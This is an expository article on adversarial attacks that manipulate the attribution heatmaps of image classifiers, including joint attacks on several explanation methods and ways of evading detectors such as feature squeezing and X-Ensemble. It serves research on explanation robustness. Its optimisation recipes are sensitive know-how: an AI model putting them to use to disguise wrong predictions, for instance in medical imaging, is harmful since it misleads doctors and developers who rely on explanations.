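# Adaptive attacks that target several explanation methods at once

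## Attribution methods and the attack on a single one

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and one input and returns an account of why the model gave its output. For image classifiers, the account is usually a heatmap that highlights the pixels that mattered to the prediction. Developers use these heatmaps to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a model to call it malignant. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can drastically alter the heatmap while the prediction stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, then made the heatmap show pictures they had chosen. Some defenders have responded by using several explanation methods together, expecting that an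 attacker who fools one will not fool the rest. A joint attack changes one input so that two or more methods show the attacker's chosen pictures at the same time. It is an adaptive attack, meaning that its designer knows the defence and targets all of it.

### Classifiers, maps and budgets

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. For a colour photograph, the $d$ numbers are the red, green and blue values of all the pixels.

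An attribution map $h(x)$ scores each input feature by how much it mattered to the prediction. Some methods score a pixel's three colour values separately, and there is no agreed way to merge the scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the largest magnitude of the three, while Dombrowski and colleagues summed the absolute values.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Most often it bounds the maximum norm, $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each one change by up to about 3 per cent of the range. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematisation of attacks on explanations, lists other choices, including the Euclidean length of the change and the number of values changed. The early attacks were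 white-box, meaning that the attacker had full access to the model and the explanation methods. A black-box attacker has only their outputs.

### What the common methods compute

Gradient saliency is the oldest and simplest of the methods in common use. A network behaves roughly like a linear function near a given image, and Simonyan and colleagues used the weights of that function as the explanation. The map is $|\partial S_c / \partial x|$, where $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$. It is large at pixels where a small change moves the score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel values, $x \odot \partial S_c / \partial x$. For a linear model without a constant term, these products sum to the output.

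A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, and it can be zero at a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ is the usual non-linearity inside neural networks. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$:

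$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

In the example, this gives $x$ a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores of integrated gradients always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output minus the baseline output. This property is called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

Other methods alter the backward pass that computes the gradient. Guided Backpropagation comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes it, the method sets negative gradients to zero on the way back, along with the gradients at units whose value was negative on the forward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) puts a relevance of 1 on the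 predicted class and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division down to the pixels. One common rule counts only the positive weights $w^+$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w^+_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\, w^+_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, propagates differences from a reference input.

SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the input, typically 10 to 50, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h(x + \eta_i)$. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that this averaging works with any gradient-based method.

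Class activation mapping (CAM) produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, which preserves spatial position. If $a_k[i,j]$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_{k,c}$ is the weight connecting that channel to class $c$, the map is $\sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k[i,j]$. CAM needs a particular arrangement of final layers. *Grad-CAM* (2016) removes that requirement by weighting the channels with gradients, so it works on many kinds of convolutional network, though its maps are also coarse.

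Some attribution methods learn a mask by optimisation. MASK searches for a small region of the image that, when replaced by noise, sharply lowers the class probability. RTS avoids a new search for every image by training a second network to output the mask in one pass.

LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) classes both as perturbation-based methods that work with any model. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. In the version that uses a baseline, features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output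 when it is switched, taken over all possible orders. With $d$ features there are $d!$ orders, so for images the average has to be estimated from a sample of orders.

Two sound methods can disagree about a model that nobody has attacked. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients scores $x_1$ at 1 and $x_2$ at 0, while the Shapley calculation scores each at one half. Both sets of scores sum to the correct total, and they call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective".

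### Comparing two maps

Judging whether an attack succeeded requires a numerical measure of how close the displayed map $a$ is to another map $b$. Four such measures are common.

| Measure | Definition | Identical maps give |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$ | 0 |
| L1 distance | $\sum_i \lvert a_i - b_i\rvert$, or its mean | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | covariance of $a$ and $b$ divided by the product of their standard deviations | 1 |
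| Top-$k$ overlap | share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the maps have in common | 1 |

These measures can give different results for the same pair of maps. Mean squared error depends mostly on a few pixels with large gaps because it squares each gap, while the L1 distance counts each gap in proportion to its size. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and does not change if one map is uniformly brighter or has more contrast. Top-$k$ overlap ignores anything ranked below $k$. Some papers also use Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's applied to ranks, or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images.

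The mean squared error between two maps also depends on their scale. Dombrowski and colleagues normalise each map so that its scores sum to one. The average score over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image is then about 0.00002, so even two quite different maps can have a very small mean squared error. Errors reported in different papers can be compared only if the papers normalised their maps in the same way.

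### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on classifiers and on explanations use projected gradient descent or a close variant. The attacker defines a loss $L(x)$ that is small when the input has the effect the attacker wants, then searches for an input with a low loss.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The model's weights stay fixed.
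3. Move every input value by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project back into the budget: if a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, reset it to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values outside the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2, often hundreds of times, and keep the best input found.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

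$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{(t)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}))\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the procedure the standard test of a classifier's robustness. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) ranks it the strongest white-box attack to date, partly because few people are looking for stronger ones. But the random restarts tested only the loss on a prediction, so they do not show that a search over attribution maps would give similarly consistent results.

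### From a disturbed map to a chosen one

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. The 2017 attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that alters the attribution map as much as possible, subject to $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ and an unchanged prediction. It has three versions, each with its own measure of difference. The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can. The targeted attack raises the scores inside a region the attacker picks, and in one example it moved the bright area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. The search takes 300 signed steps, clipping $\delta$ to the $\epsilon$ limit, and returns the most different map from the steps that left the prediction unchanged.

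The tests used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and three methods: gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Both the top-$k$ and the mass-centre attack changed the explanations far more than random noise of the same size, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb. But with a budget of 8, even shifting every pixel up or down at random left less than 30 per cent overlap among the top 1,000 pixels for all three methods. A low overlap after an attack therefore proves little unless it is compared with the overlap after random noise. The targeted version has no average score because each image needed its own target region.

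Dombrowski and colleagues asked for much more than a disturbed map. They fixed a target map $h^t$, the exact map the method should show, and minimised

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term is the explanation loss, the distance between the method's map and its target. The second is the prediction loss, which here keeps all the class scores near their original values, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The target for a picture of a dog might be the map for a picture of a cat, or an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

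Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 random ImageNet images for each of six methods: gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a variant of ordinary backpropagation that uses learned patterns. On VGG-16, a standard image network, the maps closely resembled their targets, every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. Unlike the earlier attack, this one has no hard perturbation budget in its loss, and they judged the size of the change by measuring how similar the images were afterwards. The results therefore show that small changes can be enough to manipulate the maps, but they don't give a success rate at a stated $\epsilon$.

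The field has since widened, and a 2023 survey by Baniecki and Biecek covers more than 50 papers on attacking and defending explanations and fairness measures. They sort the common attacks into ten types, some of which poison the training data or alter the model. Attacks that change the input and leave the model fixed, as the joint attack does, remained the most common. Noppel and Wressnegger add that defences against attacks on explanations are scarce compared with defences of predictions alone.

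### Why the map moves when the output does not

The toy function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$ shows the mechanism. Its sine term has a small amplitude but a high frequency, so it barely affects the output but can change the gradient a lot. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so gradient saliency rates the two features as equally important. Changing $x_2$ by 0.016 makes the gradient roughly $(1, 0)$, which removes the second feature from the explanation but changes the output by only 0.01.

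Dombrowski and colleagues put this in geometric terms. All the inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient at any point stands at right angles to it. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the output alone. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns with it. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$ scaled to length one. Under mild conditions they prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0),$$

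where $d$ is the distance travelled along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest bending nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ belongs to softplus, a smooth stand-in for ReLU that approaches the real thing as $\beta$ grows. An ordinary ReLU network corresponds to infinite $\beta$. Its surfaces have kinks, and the bound then rules nothing out. Computing the explanation on a copy of the network with a small $\beta$ tightens the bound, and in their experiments this smoothing made direct attacks noticeably less successful.

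The theorem covers only the gradient method; the support for LRP and related methods is experimental. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on how far a map can move, and a loose limit does not show that an attacker can reach any particular target.

Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier made a related argument based on the number of input dimensions. To first order, a change $\delta$ in the input alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient does not change. For a single unit $S = g(w^\top x)$, shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its weight changes each pixel's attribution score by a proportion that grows with $\sum_i |w_i|$, which tends to be large when there are many pixels. This explains the size of the change better than its pattern, because every score changes by the same factor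 and a normalised map would look the same. The pattern can change only if the network combines several such units with different weights, as real networks do. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a two-layer network that the direction that changes the map most can then differ from the one that changes the prediction most.

They also caution against blaming the explanation method for the fragility of the network. Gradient saliency still gives the correct gradient at the changed input.

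### Two goals for the attacker

The attacks so far keep the prediction and change the explanation. A biased model might appear to rely on respectable features, or a doctor might take a biopsy in the wrong place. The other goal is to change the prediction and keep the explanation innocent. An ordinary adversarial example, an input altered to make the classifier err, often produces a strange-looking map, and a person who checks the map may notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that removes this warning. It minimises

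$$\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x'), c_t) + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{int}}(h(x'), m_t)$$

within a perturbation budget, where $c_t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants and $m_t$ is the target map, for instance the map of the untouched image. They carried it out against gradient saliency, CAM, MASK and RTS, including on a skin-cancer classifier.

The two goals are nearly the same problem mathematically, since each adds a prediction loss to an explanation loss, and they differ in which of the two losses has a new target. They differ a great deal for the person looking at the screen. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) observe that anyone who sees both a picture of a dog and the label "cat" will catch the error, whatever the map looks like. A false prediction with a normal-looking map is more dangerous where people cannot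 easily check the answer, as in medical diagnosis.

### Why a defender would consult several methods

Each loss function above contains only one explanation method, so it does not control what LRP, a learned mask or SHAP would show on the same changed input. A defender can hope that at least one of those maps will still look as it did before the change, or will visibly disagree with the manipulated map. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, as inputs built to deceive one type of method often failed against another. They attributed this to the different information each type uses, such as gradients, the activations of inner layers, or the effect of altering the input. They suggested an ensemble of methods as a countermeasure, and others have proposed averaging the maps.

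Comparing methods to detect tampering has two weaknesses. Methods also disagree on untouched inputs, as the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example shows, so a mismatch is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove tampering. In addition, all the maps describe the same network at the same input, and the attacker controls that input. An attacker who knows which methods the defender will run can add a loss term for each one.

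## How far an attack on one method fools another

An attack on one explanation method transfers to the extent that it also fools a different method applied to the same input. If an image built to fool integrated gradients also fooled Grad-CAM, LRP and every other method the defender ran, the attacker could use a single explanation loss and would not need a joint attack. How much transfer to expect depends on whether the attacker wants to leave the second method's map unchanged, make it show a chosen picture or only spoil it, because these goals differ considerably in difficulty.

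### Keeping the old maps while the prediction changes

Zhang and colleagues measured transfer with their own attack, ADV2. They altered ImageNet photographs so that ResNet-50, a standard image network, misclassified them into randomly chosen classes, with the untouched photograph's map as the target map. For each of four explanation methods, they took a random set of images built against that method and computed the maps that the other three gave. They measured the L1 distance between each new map and the same method's map of the untouched photograph, divided by the number of pixels. Lower scores mean a more successful attack. The bottom row shows results for ordinary projected gradient descent on the prediction, with no explanation loss.

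| Image built against | CAM | RTS | MASK | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MASK | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| The prediction only | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Each attack worked on the method it targeted. Images built against CAM scored 0.05 on CAM but 0.18 on MASK, and images built against MASK scored 0.09 on MASK but 0.74 on RTS. The attack that ignored explanations scored between 0.10 and 0.28. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a second method's maps look about as bad as if the attacker had ignored explanations, and that transfer "seems low".

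The results support a slightly weaker claim. Each column has its own scale, so scores should be compared with the prediction-only attack in the bottom row of the same column. On gradient saliency, the images built against CAM scored 0.09, barely better than the prediction-only attack's 0.10. On RTS, the same images scored 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the prediction-only attack and 0.01 for an attack aimed at RTS, so they closed about two-fifths of the gap between those two attacks. Of the twelve pairings of one method with another, six beat the prediction-only attack, one tied with it and five did worse, including all three in which the attack targeted MASK.

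The 0.74 is the oddest figure in the table, and no other is close to it. RTS maps are nearly black and white, so a mean difference of 0.74 implies that roughly three-quarters of the map flipped. An attacker who fooled MASK would have been much easier to catch with RTS than one who ignored explanations. It is hard to tell how meaningful the figure is, since the table covers one network and includes no measure of spread. The table also omits how many images would have passed inspection, although elsewhere in the paper a map counts as plausible if its highlighted area overlaps the original one by more than half.

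Zhang and colleagues speculate that attacks transfer poorly because each method leaves out part of the network's behaviour. MASK does not use the network's inner layers, and CAM does not account for how the prediction responds to changes in the input. RTS depends on a separate encoder and on what its masking network learned in training. On this account, an attacker who targets one method has to keep the network's behaviour looking normal in only one respect. The partial transfer from CAM to RTS fits this explanation, because the encoder in RTS is itself a ResNet trained on ImageNet and so probably computes similar deep features. But the experiment included only one method from each family, so it could not test whether an attack on one method also fools closely related ones, as the explanation predicts.

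Zhang, Chao and colleagues reached a much less reassuring conclusion about chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They trained two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and tested seven explanation methods on 202 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. In one experiment, they altered each X-ray to reverse the prediction without changing the integrated-gradients map, then computed maps from the other six methods for the altered image.

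The networks' AUC, the probability that a network ranks an X-ray with the finding above one without it, fell from between 0.83 and 0.93 to 0.02 or less, so they ranked almost every such pair in the wrong order. On ResNet-152, the six other maps still had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 to 0.88 with the originals, not far below the 0.81 to 0.88 for integrated gradients itself. The lowest similarity was 0.56 to 0.62, for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121. Zhang, Chao and colleagues warn that several methods can agree with one another and all be unfaithful to the prediction.

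These results are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because they don't include an attack on the prediction alone for comparison. The six maps may have changed little because the attack on integrated gradients also preserved them, or because reversing these predictions never changes the maps much. The distinction hardly matters to a radiologist, since seven maps that look roughly as they did before offer little warning. It matters more to an attacker, because the second possibility would mean that even the single explanation loss was unnecessary.

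Zhang, Chao and colleagues also fed images built on three of their own models to a commercial prototype whose weights and architecture they did not have, so the attack had to carry over to another model as well. The prototype's AUC dropped by 8.6 per cent, and the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. But its predictions moved far less than in the main experiment, so the maps would be expected to change less too.

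### Carrying a chosen picture to a second method

Transfer between methods is easier to test when the attack aims for a map different from the original, because a second method is unlikely to produce that target map by chance. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested this with Guided Backpropagation and LRP, which are fairly similar because both alter the backward pass. They changed 100 images so that the Guided Backpropagation map of each on VGG-16 would resemble that of another photograph, then computed the LRP maps of the changed images.

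The maps of any two photographs are somewhat similar, and how similar depends on the method. Rieger and Hansen therefore subtracted the similarity before the attack and scored only the gain. They plotted each image as a point, with the gain for Guided Backpropagation on one axis and the gain for LRP on the other. If the attack transferred completely, the points would lie on the diagonal. For most images, both Pearson correlation and overlap among the top 10 per cent of pixels rose more for Guided Backpropagation than for LRP. An appendix has scatter plots for other pairs of methods, including pairs with gradient saliency and integrated gradients.

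A point off the diagonal means only that the LRP map moved less than the map under attack. The LRP map could still have moved much of the way to the target, and Rieger and Hansen report no average for the transferred attacks that would show how far. Their result does show that an attack works less well on a method it wasn't aimed at. A defender who keeps the choice of method secret or picks one at random relies on this difference. Rieger and Hansen examine that setting separately from the case in which the attacker knows that the defender averages several maps. They had expected poor transfer because these attacks exploit places where the gradient changes sharply over a short distance. They also note that an earlier attack, which changed the network's weights instead of the input, transferred to all the methods considered.

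In the second X-ray experiment, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tried to make the explanation map show a bright square in its top right corner without changing the prediction. They attacked each of the seven methods directly, and also applied the other six methods to the images built against integrated gradients. The scores below are for ResNet-152.

| Method | Similarity to the square, direct attack | Similarity to the square, image built against integrated gradients | Similarity to the original map, same image |
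|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| XRAI | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The attack on integrated gradients also moved the gradient saliency and gradient times input maps almost all the way to the square. It moved the map from XRAI, which adds up integrated-gradients scores over regions of the image, most of the way. The ADV2 experiment did not include methods this closely related, and here the attacker fooled three extra methods with almost no extra effort.

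The attack transferred only partly to Grad-CAM. The transferred map's similarity to the square was 0.60, close to the 0.65 of a direct attack, but its similarity to the original map was higher, at 0.75. After a direct attack, similarity to the original was only 0.32. On DenseNet-121, the transferred score for Grad-CAM was 0.28. The attack barely transferred to SmoothGrad, which scored 0.27 on one network and 0.34 on the other. A likely reason is that SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, and a change tuned to exact pixel values loses much of its effect once noise is added. A direct attack on SmoothGrad was much more effective, reaching 0.82 on ResNet-152.

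The transfer scores are identical to the last digit for all five findings, and the AUC printed beside them, 0.88, is the average over the findings. The scores therefore amount to one averaged result rather than five separate confirmations. The tables also omit how similar the maps were to the square before the attack, which would be the natural zero point for the scale. The corner square is a simple target and looks the same for every method. The close link between integrated gradients and gradient saliency would hinder an attacker who wanted a different picture from each.

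The changes to the X-rays were hard to see. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of original and altered images from the direct attacks and tried to pick the altered one. One was right in 23.3 per cent of pairs and the other in 44.8 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The first radiologist scored so far below chance that they may well have seen a difference but mistaken the original for the altered image.

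### Spoiling the maps without choosing them

An attacker who only wants the explanation to be wrong has a much easier job. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe an attack that needs the model's predictions and explanations but not its weights or gradients, and that changes the image in a single step:

1. Find the class that the model ranks second for the image, for instance "cat" for a picture of a dog.
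2. Take the picture that the model most confidently assigns to that class and compute its attribution map.
3. Select a share of the features with the highest positive scores in that map.
4. Blend those pixel values into the original image with a low weight, between 0.03 and 0.15.

The experiments used ImageNet pictures and two networks, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16. The explanation methods were gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines to approximate Shapley values. Success was measured by the total absolute change in the map, as a percentage of the original map's total. With a weight of 0.03 and the top 20 per cent of positive features, the gradient saliency map on ViT-B16 changed by 57.7 per cent and the DeepLIFT SHAP map by 88.6 per cent. The model's confidence in its prediction changed by less than 1.5 percentage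 points in both cases.

The attack by Pesce and colleagues works on all three methods, but they did not test whether it transfers between them. They used each method to choose which pixels to blend in, then scored only that method's map of the altered image. An image made with one method may or may not disturb the other two.

Pesce and colleagues' comparison with random noise is more informative. On ResNet-18, the attack changed gradient saliency by 56.4 per cent and DeepLIFT SHAP by 49.0 per cent, while Gaussian noise at the same settings changed them by 45.7 and 41.9 per cent. Their claim that the attack significantly outperforms noise at equal weight holds on ViT-B16, where noise changed gradient saliency by only 30.3 per cent. But on ResNet-18, when the attack altered only 1 or 5 per cent of the features, noise changed DeepLIFT SHAP more than the attack did at every weight they tried.

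The noise rows come close to the missing transfer test. On ResNet-18, the drops in confidence from noise are identical to the last digit in the two methods' results, so both methods were apparently run on the same noisy images. If so, the same image disturbed both maps by over 40 per cent, although the noise was not specific to either method. Ghorbani and colleagues' random pixel shifts had a similar effect on their three methods, and in the ADV2 table the prediction-only attack altered all four maps, although it targeted none of them.

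Good evidence shows that disturbing many maps is easy. Steering them all to chosen pictures is hard when an attack is transferred to an unrelated method, though the X-ray results include exceptions among related gradient-based methods. This doesn't show that steering is hard for an attacker who targets every method from the start. SmoothGrad, for example, went from 0.27 to 0.82 when the attack was aimed at it.

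ADV2 could also steer each of the four explanation methods alone. Zhang and colleagues set a bright patch of random shape and position as the target, and the resulting maps were at an L1 distance from the patch of 0.04 for CAM, 0.07 for RTS, 0.15 for MASK and 0.10 for gradient saliency. The maps were at least 0.42 from the originals for the first three methods but only 0.16 for gradient saliency, so the attack's success there was less clear. No image had to match the targets for two methods at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could minimise the explanation loss over all the defender's methods together, but they left this to future work.

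## The combined objective and its variants

An attacker who faces several explanation methods can write one loss that covers them all, starting from the loss of ADV2. Zhang and colleagues first stated their attack with strict conditions: find the smallest change to the image such that the classifier outputs the chosen class $c_t$ and the explanation method outputs exactly the target map $m_t$. Both conditions are highly non-linear in a real network, so they moved them into the loss and made the size of the change the limit:

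$$\min_{x'}\; -\log f_{c_t}(x') + \lambda\,\|h(x') - m_t\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $f_{c_t}(x')$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c_t$, so the prediction loss falls to zero as that probability approaches one.

### One term for each method

Suppose the defender runs $K$ methods $h_1, \dots, h_K$ and the attacker has a target map $m_k$ for each. The joint attack then solves

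$$\min_{x'}\; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x'), c_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, e_k(x'), \qquad e_k(x') = \|h_k(x') - m_k\|^2,$$

within the same budget. With $K = 1$ this is ADV2. If $c_t$ is the class the model already predicts, the attack keeps the prediction and changes the maps. The weights $\lambda_k$ need care because the methods' losses can differ greatly in scale.

Zhang and colleagues suggested this extension without testing it, but they did test a different extra term, meant to evade feature squeezing. This detector simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and raises an alarm if the prediction changes much. The extra term penalised any difference between the predictions before and after smoothing. With one type of smoothing, the detector had caught 98.6 per cent of the images aimed at MASK and 99.0 per cent of those aimed at RTS. The extra term reduced these rates to 16.5 and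 3.4 per cent, and the maps stayed about as close to their targets as before. With another type of smoothing, the detector still caught about half of the MASK images. The attack could therefore accommodate another term, although this one concerned the prediction, and matching a second attribution map may be harder.

Once the conditions are combined into a sum, a low total no longer means that each condition holds, because a very good match on one method can offset a poor match on another. The attacker therefore needs a separate rule for deciding whether the attack on an image has succeeded, and that rule depends on what the defender looks at.

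### Four meanings of success

Write $\bar h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k h_k(x')$ for the mean of the methods' maps and $\tau$ for the largest error the attacker can tolerate.

| Criterion | Condition on the changed image | Target maps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean map | $\lVert \bar h - m \rVert^2 \le \tau$ | One |
| Every method | $e_k \le \tau_k$ for each $k$ | One per method |
| Worst method | $\max_k e_k$ as low as possible | One per method |
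| Consistency check | The maps differ from one another by no more than the defender allows | None |

The mean-map criterion applies when the defender displays only an aggregate explanation. In the simplest version, which Rieger and Hansen call AGG-Mean, the defender scales each map so that its scores sum to one and then averages the maps. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups of people, uses a more general weighted average, with a non-negative weight for each method and weights that sum to one. The attacker needs to know both the methods and their weights, as the attacker does in Rieger and Hansen's experiments on averaging.

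If a defender displays the maps side by side, the attack must meet the every-method criterion, and the weighted sum is only a rough guide to whether it does. Suppose one image gives errors of 0.01 and 0.09 on two equally weighted methods, and another gives 0.06 on both. The first image has the lower sum, 0.10 against 0.12, but if an error above 0.07 looks wrong to the defender, only the second image succeeds.

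Minimising the largest error avoids that mistake. This is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{k}\; e_k(x') \;=\; \min_{x'} \max_{w}\; \sum_{k} w_k\, e_k(x'),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the inner maximisation can always put all the weight on the largest error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, also give the problem in an equivalent form: find the smallest number $t$ for which some permitted input keeps every loss at or below $t$. The worst-method criterion is therefore the every-method criterion with one shared tolerance, made as strict as possible. If the methods need different tolerances, the attacker can divide each $e_k$ by its own $\tau_k$ first.

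The research on this min-max problem concerns attacks on several classifiers, so it applies to explanation methods only by analogy. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) compares a black-box min-max attack with one that minimises the average loss over several combinations of model and class. The min-max attack did much better on the combination that was hardest to fool.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) treats the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses at random among several changes. The same idea applies when a defender picks one explanation method at random. Suppose one changed image fools only method A and another fools only method B. An attacker who chooses between them with equal probability has a 50% chance of success whichever method the defender picks, but neither image works against a defender who looks at both maps.

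### Passing a check without a target

Under the consistency criterion, the attacker has to make the model predict wrongly while keeping the maps similar enough to one another to avoid an alarm. The maps don't have to show any particular picture. The methods disagree somewhat even on unmodified images, so the defender has to set the alarm threshold above that level, which lets the attacker's maps disagree somewhat without being detected.

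*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) sets up a related problem with its defence, X-Ensemble. The defence uses four explanation methods: gradient saliency, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP. It trains a separate neural network for each method to detect whether that method's map comes from a clean or an attacked image, and it does not compare the maps with each other. A fifth network takes the image itself as input, and a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, combines the five outputs.

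To attack the whole system, they joined the classifier and the detectors into one function. Let $F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$ out of $L$, and let detector $D_k(x)$ be positive when it suspects an attack. The joined function $G$ keeps the original scores and adds one artificial class per detector:

$$G(x)_i = F(x)_i \;\text{ for } i \le L, \qquad G(x)_{L+k} = \big(D_k(x) + 1\big)\,\max_j F(x)_j .$$

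If the classifier's scores are positive, detector $k$'s artificial class scores higher than every real class whenever that detector flags an input. An input that $G$ assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class therefore fools the classifier and evades every detector in $G$. The attacker can search for such an input by running an ordinary targeted classifier attack on $G$.

This objective differs from fooling the defence itself in two ways. It requires that no included detector raise an alarm, which is stricter than necessary because the random forest might tolerate a single alarm. It also omits the LRP detector, because the attack could not compute the second derivatives it needed for LRP. The defence did use that detector on the two smaller of the three image collections, so there the attack did not try to fool one part of the defence.

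### The mean and its members

When every method has the same target $m$, an exact identity links the mean-map criterion to the every-method criterion. Split each method's error into its distance from the mean map and the mean map's distance from the target:

$$h_k - m = (h_k - \bar h) + (\bar h - m).$$

Squaring and averaging over the methods gives two squared terms and a cross term, $\frac{2}{K}(\bar h - m)\cdot\sum_k (h_k - \bar h)$. The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. What remains is

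$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\|h_k - m\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar h - m\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\|h_k - \bar h\|^2 .$$

The average squared error of the methods equals the squared error of their mean plus their spread around it.

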